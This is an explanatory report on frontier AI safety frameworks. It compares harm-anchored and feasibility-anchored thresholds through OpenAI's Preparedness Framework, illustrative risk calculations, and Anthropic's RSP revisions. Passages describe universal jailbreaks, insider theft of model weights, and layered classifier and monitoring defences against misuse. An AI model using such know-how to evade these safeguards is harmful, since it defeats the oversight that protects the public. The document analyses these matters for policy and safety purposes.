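# Do AI Developers' Safety Thresholds Follow Tolerable Harm or Achievable Safeguards?

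## What is a safety threshold, and what can it be based on?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it will look for in its most advanced models and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These policies cover a few extreme dangers. Nearly all include help with biological or chemical weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, and about half include AI systems that could automate AI research. A safety threshold is the point at which the policy requires the developer to act, by testing further, adding protections, delaying a release or halting training.

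Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and named it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, lists twelve companies with such policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI in March 2026, gives the same total. The companies keep revising their policies. Five of the largest developers had published fuller versions by the time of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and the RSP reached version 3.4 that July.

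Governments gave the practice a common form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary but fairly demanding. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how it had chosen them. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, stayed below those thresholds. In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework at the end of 2025, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

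### From test to decision

Frameworks use an if-then rule that requires certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it covers every step and the company has since taken a model through all of them.

OpenAI starts by running automated tests on every new frontier model before release. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because the same model may be able to do more with better tools later.

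Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a description in words rather than a score. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether it has. The committee can ask for laboratory studies or probing by experts before deciding.

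This comparison is less reliable than it sounds. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

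When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards attached to that threshold. At the "High" level, OpenAI must protect the model against theft during development and have protections against misuse in place before release. These might include refusals that hold up against manipulation, user monitoring, or access limited to people the company trusts. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

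Next, OpenAI staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could still come about, with the safeguard against each and the evidence that it works, and assesses the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI worked through this sequence with a model named Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. A model has that ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules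 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company lost two weeks of one kind of training to the pause and that its largest planned run was still on hold. (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models; OpenAI stated that Astra had no part in the exploit against it.) On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

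So a capability threshold limits the release of an ability without matching safeguards, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Astra crossed OpenAI's highest capability threshold and went on sale the same week. OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards matched.

### Compute, capability and risk

Developers could set thresholds in other units. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, compared the main options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

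A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold soon misses dangerous models and catches harmless ones. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter. Experts surveyed in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided over its value in general but widely agreed that it should not be the only criterion.

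A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack such data, and some of the failures they worry about have never happened. The Forum acknowledged that risk thresholds are most directly linked to what society cares about, but judged them hard to put into practice for now.

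A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose an unacceptable risk. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testing for an ability is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and capability thresholds have become the usual choice. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's. Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then asks whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause one.

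The Forum's definition contains the word "unacceptable", and someone has to decide what that means. A capability threshold specifies what a developer should test for, but doesn't by itself show how much risk the developer was prepared to accept when it chose that ability over a lesser one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition gives the size of the harm but not its likelihood, so nobody can tell from it whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of such an event would be too much, or one in a million. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and attaches no number to it. The Future of Life Institute noted that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

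### Starting from harm or from safeguards

A developer can set a safety threshold by deciding how much harm is tolerable, then working out which abilities and protections would keep the danger below that level. Such a threshold is harm-anchored. Setting it numerically requires a chain of estimates from the model's ability to the eventual damage. A developer can instead find out what safeguards can achieve at acceptable cost and set the limit there, which makes the threshold feasibility-anchored. These are descriptive labels that the companies do not apply to their own thresholds.

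When safeguards fall short, a developer with a harm-anchored limit has to stop, however inconvenient that is, while one with a feasibility-anchored limit does what it can and carries on. The two kinds of limit also change for different reasons. If engineers invent a much better and cheaper filter against misuse, a feasibility-anchored limit should get stricter, since the developer can now achieve more, while a harm-anchored limit should stay where it is. Evidence that an attack would kill more people than experts had assumed should make only the harm-anchored limit stricter.

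The main clauses of the Seoul commitments are harm-anchored by this test. Signatories must first say what level of risk would be intolerable, and must not proceed if they cannot get below it. But a definition at the end of the text allows companies to define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, deployment contexts or "implemented safeguards". A signatory could therefore base its threshold partly on the safeguards it has, provided it explained how it arrived at that threshold.

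### Where feasibility comes in

A developer could use either kind of reasoning to make at least three choices in a framework: which capability triggers action, which safeguard it must then apply, and how much residual risk it will accept.

A threshold's trigger can depend partly on what the developer can measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, in part because that field is "more tractable to assess" than the others. It also has a harm-based reason, which is that automated AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers. OpenAI similarly tracks a risk fully only if it can measure the capability behind it.

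This is feasibility in a loose sense, because the limit is on what can be measured rather than on which safeguards are achievable. A danger that nobody can test for makes a poor trigger, however severe it is. It would be different if a company raised its trigger because it could not provide the protections that the old one required.

Anthropic's policy also gives a clearer example of the second choice. One of its thresholds describes AI that could replace the few specialists able to devise a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not reliably bypass the model's protections or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. That would probably require Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's security scale, a level Williams and Freund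 describe as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic's plan for itself is more modest. It will keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, extend them to more uses of the model, and draw up policy recommendations for detecting such threats early.

Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable", and it cited RAND's view that Level 5, the next step up, is "currently not possible". In this case, the trigger and the recommendation to the industry are based on harm, but the company's own commitments are based largely on what it expects to manage alone.

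OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the residual risk of severe harm, which could mean reducing it to a tolerable level or as far as the company can. Its clause on rivals is clearer. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Its rationale is that the rival's model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce the risk to the world. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

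This is reasoning from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that many models may each add too little risk to cross anyone's threshold but together add a great deal, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Measuring added risk against a baseline fixed at one date, such as 2023, avoids that problem but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed. Feasibility and competition are hard to separate here, because what one company's safeguards can achieve depends on what its rivals release.

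One framework can give different kinds of answer to these questions because each requires different knowledge. A specialist in pathogens can describe a dangerous ability without knowing whether any defence against it exists. Engineers and budget-holders have to work out whether there is a defence and what it costs. How much remaining risk to accept is a value judgement, and the Forum itself concedes that developers should not have the final say on it. Google DeepMind's framework has the same division. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines its thresholds as capability levels at which models may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which deliberately leaves safeguards out of the definition. Before the external launch of a model that has reached a threshold, the company must show that it has reduced the risks to "manageable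 levels", a phrase that could refer to the harm or to the company's ability to cope with it.

The choices are also not independent in practice. If crossing a threshold would oblige a developer to adopt safeguards it cannot afford, or to stop work, it has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the RSP in 2026. Feasibility can therefore influence whether a developer judges that its model has reached a threshold, even one defined purely by harm. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept them.

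## How would a threshold be derived from tolerable harm?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a developer could derive a capability threshold from tolerable harm. The process starts with a risk threshold, such as a maximum number of expected deaths a year, ideally chosen by a regulator. The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to those deaths, with probabilities where possible. The developer uses the risk model to find the level of capability at which expected harm would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold there. The developer also looks for safeguards that would bring the harm back below the limit, and must apply them to any system that crosses the threshold.

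In 2024 the leading companies were doing part of this. They worked out how an ability might lead to catastrophe, but Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether it could happen, not how likely it was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has good defences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found phrases such as "meaningful uplift" too vague to enforce consistently.

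### Choosing the limit

Some industries have had numerical limits on risk for decades. US aviation guidance limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Regulators have set limits on tolerable risk by looking at the risks people already accept, for example when driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most had copied. Many regulators therefore use the same limit for the risk to one person, one in a million a year. They agree much less about disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. So an AI regulator could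 not just look up how much harm is tolerable. It could try to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators have done this using company revenue to measure the benefits, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

The regulator would also have to decide which harm to count. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the marginal risk, meaning the increase over a baseline. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if each company's baseline includes the models it expects from its rivals, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that developers were still using inconsistent baselines.

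A regulator may set a looser limit because safeguards are expensive, which makes the limit partly feasibility-anchored even though it is measured in deaths. Many industries avoid this by using two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule is known as "as low as reasonably practicable". The cost of safeguards then affects how far below the upper limit the operator must bring the risk, but not the upper limit itself.

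### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator is worried that an AI model will help people carry out biological attacks, and estimates the harm like this:

*added deaths per year = attempts per year × rise in success rate × deaths per success × share of misuse not blocked*

Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt an attack, that the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 percentage point, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average, since the model would add about one successful attack every five years.

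Suppose the regulator will tolerate 10 extra deaths a year, equivalent to one extra successful attack every thousand years. Safeguards can then allow only 10 of those 2,000 deaths, or 0.5%, so they must block 99.5% of misuse.

If the best available safeguards block 95%, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year, ten times the limit. A developer bound by the limit can't release the model in this form. It might instead offer the model to a small group of vetted customers, or wait for better safeguards. A developer with a feasibility-anchored rule would install the 95% safeguards and release the model, in effect accepting 100 expected deaths a year, even if no one had calculated that figure.

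The same equation gives the capability threshold. Without safeguards, the model reaches the limit once it raises the success rate by 0.005 percentage points, or one extra success in 20,000 attempts. With the 95% safeguards, it reaches the limit at an increase of 0.1 percentage points. The threshold therefore depends on which safeguards the developer assumes, unless the developer defines it for a model without safeguards, as Google DeepMind does.

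Nobody knows how many groups would really try, however. Suppose the regulator can say only that the number is somewhere between 2 and 200, a hundredfold range:

| Attempts per year (invented) | Added deaths without safeguards | Share of misuse to block | Added deaths if safeguards block 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 95% | 10 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 99.5% | 100 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 99.95% | 1,000 |

The existing safeguards just meet the limit at the low end of the range but miss it by a factor of a hundred at the high end. A company keen to release a model could choose a figure near the low end without changing the limit or exaggerating how well its safeguards work. If the number of deaths per attack were equally uncertain, the highest estimate could be 10,000 times the lowest.

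The equation also leaves out the possibilities that AI leads more people to attempt an attack, that some attackers don't use this model, and that attackers blocked by its safeguards switch to a rival model. It gives one attack that kills 10,000 people the same weight as 10,000 separate deaths. Some regulators are stricter about large disasters. For example, the Dutch limit for nuclear accidents lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

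### Arguments for and against

Risk thresholds directly limit what society cares about, and they put different dangers in the same unit. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without realising it. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would reveal this, but a limit makes someone more likely to act on them. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable once it has seen the estimate. Risk thresholds also leave developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards.

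The most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable because of a lack of data on past failures. The information that does exist is also held by different organizations. In the worked example, the company would know most about the share of misuse it blocks, while intelligence agencies would know most about the number of attempts.

Some critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that its developers can't foresee or take responsibility for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but think a regulator could narrow the scope, for example to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company in the chain could be held accountable. Another objection is that it is very hard to agree on a tolerable number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make that judgement implicitly whenever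 they release a model.

A company that can't change the limit also has more reason to produce a low estimate. Regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. They could also have different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one assessor controls the total.

Because the estimates are so weak, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It might also find that its capability threshold allows too much risk and keep it anyway, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible, but it makes the approach hard to check, because outsiders may be unable to tell a threshold informed by a risk estimate from one the company chose for other reasons.

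The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked 166 specialists in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements. They generally agreed that thresholds should be justified, but not on how to justify them. The options included cost-benefit analysis, limits from other industries, expert opinion and studies of how much AI helps people. The specialists also agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit.

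### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is the easiest place to try the method because there are many real attacks to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the organisation SaferAI, presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The team first estimated these four quantities without AI, using case studies and intelligence on past attacks. It then estimated how each quantity would change as AI systems solved harder problems on two cybersecurity tests.

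Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert gave about 50 estimates, each with a range, then discussed them with the others and revised them. This took so much work that the team used a language model, playing five different experts, for the other eight scenarios. A computer simulation then drew thousands of combinations of values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

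The team estimated that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The two groups largely agreed about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but disagreed about quantities such as how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

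Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts could see where they disagree, and hope policymakers will eventually use such estimates to set limits. They didn't propose a tolerable level of damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) is at an earlier stage. It sketches a network of probabilities for phishing, in which the AI's skill with language and the quality of the victim's email filter both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. It calls for more research on how to build and test such networks.

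In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) went further and compared an estimate of harm with a limit. They started from a global cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year if it were available to the public. They took their limit, $1 billion, from California's law on frontier AI. Safeguards would therefore have to cut the added cost to about 1.5% of the estimate, which in the worked example is equivalent to blocking 98.5% of misuse.

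Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, ordinary safety filters would still leave $39.3 billion of added harm. Restricting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion, which is under the limit. But nobody has measured how well either safeguard works against the attackers in the model. Anterola and colleagues chose their effectiveness figures themselves and describe them as targets for auditors to check.

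The starting figure is also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the permitted exposure ranges from about 7% down to 0.7%. Public access exceeds the limit across the whole range, which shows that a rough estimate can still be useful when the harm is far above the limit. The estimate is less useful for deciding whether restricted access is safe enough, because that depends on how well the safeguards work, which has not been measured.

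There are other reasons to treat the $67.9 billion with caution:

- The $1 billion in the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes.
- The calculation ignores the help that AI gives defenders. If this cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the more common crimes, such as phishing and email fraud, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.
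- The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, so the calculation uses a 60% success rate for the most similar real attacks. Multiplying estimates for the separate stages, taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, gives only 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold gap unresolved.

They also propose a capability threshold, which a model would cross if it could complete the whole simulated attack. They base it on the fact that no model before 2026 had done so, not on the $1 billion limit, and write that it would stand even if the damage estimates changed. On their own figures, a model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in damage, because their estimates for common crimes don't depend on that test. A threshold derived strictly from the limit would have to be much lower.

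Anterola and colleagues judged that they could not yet model the harm from AI that automates AI research. Instead, they looked for a level that the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already implied, and arrived at AI progress five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

### Biological weapons and the laboratory trial

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a numerical limit for biological weapons. They divided an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplied the chances of getting through each. Even without a limit, this calculation shows how much help with one stage could raise the risk. If planning used to succeed half the time, a model that made it succeed every time could at most double the overall chance of a successful attack, and making and spreading the agent might remain just as hard. But attackers may have several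 ways to obtain a pathogen, and a calculation that considers only one will underestimate the risk.

The numbers needed for this derivation are hard to find. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no record to check an estimate against, and there is no equivalent of the dose data regulators use to limit impurities in medicines. There is also no test that covers the whole attack, has been validated by several developers, and isn't already passed by current models.

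Researchers can at least measure part of the rise in success rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

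Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference could have been due to chance. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

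The upper figure is probably the most useful of these for a risk model. It suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at a typical task. But the trial was too small to measure the effect precisely. The researchers had expected 19% of people without AI to complete the core tasks, and with so few successes they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In the worked example, without safeguards, one extra success in 20,000 attempts was enough to reach the limit, and no trial of a practical size could detect an increase that small.

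Estimating the added harm from a ratio also requires a baseline, the chance that an attack would succeed without AI. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is one in 1,000 and that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely. With 20 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, AI adds 84 expected deaths a year, which the 95% safeguards would reduce to about 4. If the baseline is one in 100, the same ratio adds 840 deaths, and the safeguards would leave 42, well over the limit of 10. The trial can't settle which baseline is right, because laboratory tasks are only part of an attack. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the tasks into one project or turn a virus into a weapon.

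Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since newer models and tools may help more and people may get better at using them. But their trial offers a rare check on expert judgement, on which these risk models depend heavily. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both predictions were too high, and the 15-point advantage they expected from AI did not appear.

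## How did Anthropic set and revise its thresholds?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it described some dangerous abilities, matched them with sets of safeguards, and promised not to go ahead without those safeguards. It did not start from a tolerable number of deaths. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since. The most important revision, in February 2026, changed the promise, while others changed the abilities or the safeguards.

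### The original levels

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic described both levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. Williams and Freund explain that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

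In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". As worded, this promise bases the limit on tolerable harm, although Anthropic did not put a number on "acceptable". In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had always expected some of the later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by then. On this account, the company knowingly accepted a limit that it might be unable to meet.

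However, not all the original triggers had a firm basis in harm. One trigger for ASL-3 was autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it chose this trigger partly to have a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were.

### Version 2.0 and the first year's lapses

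In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the rule that a model able to replicate autonomously needed ASL-3 safeguards. Instead, the company would only test such a model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first described, wasn't dangerous enough to need ASL-3. It also added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI development. At the time, it judged that none of its models had reached a threshold for potentially harmful abilities.

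Version 2.0 also made many of the rules less specific:

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to repeat the full tests | Every three months | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective computation | The short interval led to rushed tests |
| What to show | Results on tests named in advance | An argument that the model is well short of the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict |
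| Safety margin | Sixfold | An informal estimate of how much further progress would add | Nobody could yet calculate a precise margin |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific measures | The result that the measures must achieve | Knowledge of risks and safeguards was still improving |

The sixfold margin was meant to give early warning, by leaving room for models to grow before they reached a dangerous level.

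Along with the new version, Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of the old one. It had finished its latest tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

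The missing techniques probably mattered most, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't badly underestimated its models, and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It kept its standard for testing techniques and began tracking the gaps. But it doubled the testing interval and dropped the sixfold margin, so in those two cases it changed the rule to fit what it could do. The difficulty was with testing, though, and in version 2.0 Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

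### A second weapons threshold

The existing weapons threshold mainly covered people with modest resources and expertise. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic added a higher threshold for AI that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic wanted to make clear which abilities would require stronger safeguards than ASL-3, but it had still not worked out those safeguards in detail.

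The same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company now promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in levels, so the old approach added needless complexity. That objection is reasonable, but the old promise would have required the company to define its ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards less than two months after the revision.

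### Insiders and the activation of ASL-3

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse of the model, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's protections.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by amending a footnote. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without showing that it could stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

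Anthropic gave a reason based on harm. It said the danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than from stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

This argument shows at most that one of two routes to the same harm is likelier. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, which would also give many people an unprotected model. The timing is another reason for doubt. Insiders are among the hardest attackers to stop, and Anthropic activated the standard later that month, so the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic could have written the footnote because it had reassessed the threat or because its security fell short.

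gentic.news reported that Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold. To release a model to the public under the deployment standard, the company had to show that its safeguards held up when testers tried hard to break them. For internal work and trusted users, it could rely on access controls and monitoring instead.

In October 2024, Anthropic had published a plan for protecting the model in four layers:

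- Access controls set the protections for each group of users, and allow exceptions for vetted users with a legitimate need.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read requests and answers as they are written and block dangerous content.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations more closely afterwards, using a cheap model to pick out suspicious ones for a stronger model to study.
- A rapid-response process finds new jailbreaks and retrains the classifiers to stop them.

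To prevent theft of the weights, the company planned to require more than one person's approval for access, let only approved software run on staff computers, and plant fake weights to expose intruders. These plans were not binding. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on how it had implemented the two standards, including its analysis of likely attackers and routes of attack.

Activation is good evidence that a threshold can push a company to build safeguards. The requirement dated from 2023, and Anthropic wrote that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply. Because it managed this alone and at "reasonable costs", activation didn't test its promise to pause or show what it would have done if the safeguards had been unaffordable.

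### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says the previous policy had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, even if its rivals did not do the same. The new version replaced this commitment with a table. For each capability threshold, one column gives the plan Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and the next gives its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

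Anthropic's general duty to pause disappeared with the old commitment, and pausing is now mostly a matter of judgement. Its only remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. Some readers wondered whether the company could still pause in other cases, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it could. The current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

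Version 2.1 required more than ASL-3 for a model that crossed the second weapons threshold. Version 3.0 likewise turns this requirement into a recommendation, for security at about RAND's Level 4. It also raises the concern about insiders again, but only in its recommendations. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to restrain even a developer's chief executive.

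Anthropic also stopped using ASLs to define future safeguards because it found lists of controls too rigid. It now recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models are safe. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments had become less interested in regulation, and the higher safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve. Some of these safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action. Anthropic had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

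Because of that choice, outsiders can still compare what Anthropic does with the harm-based standard. But that standard no longer binds the company, and the plan that does is based on what is feasible. Anthropic made the change before its models reached the higher levels, though some had clearly come close to its thresholds.

### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious, yet achievable" goals. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

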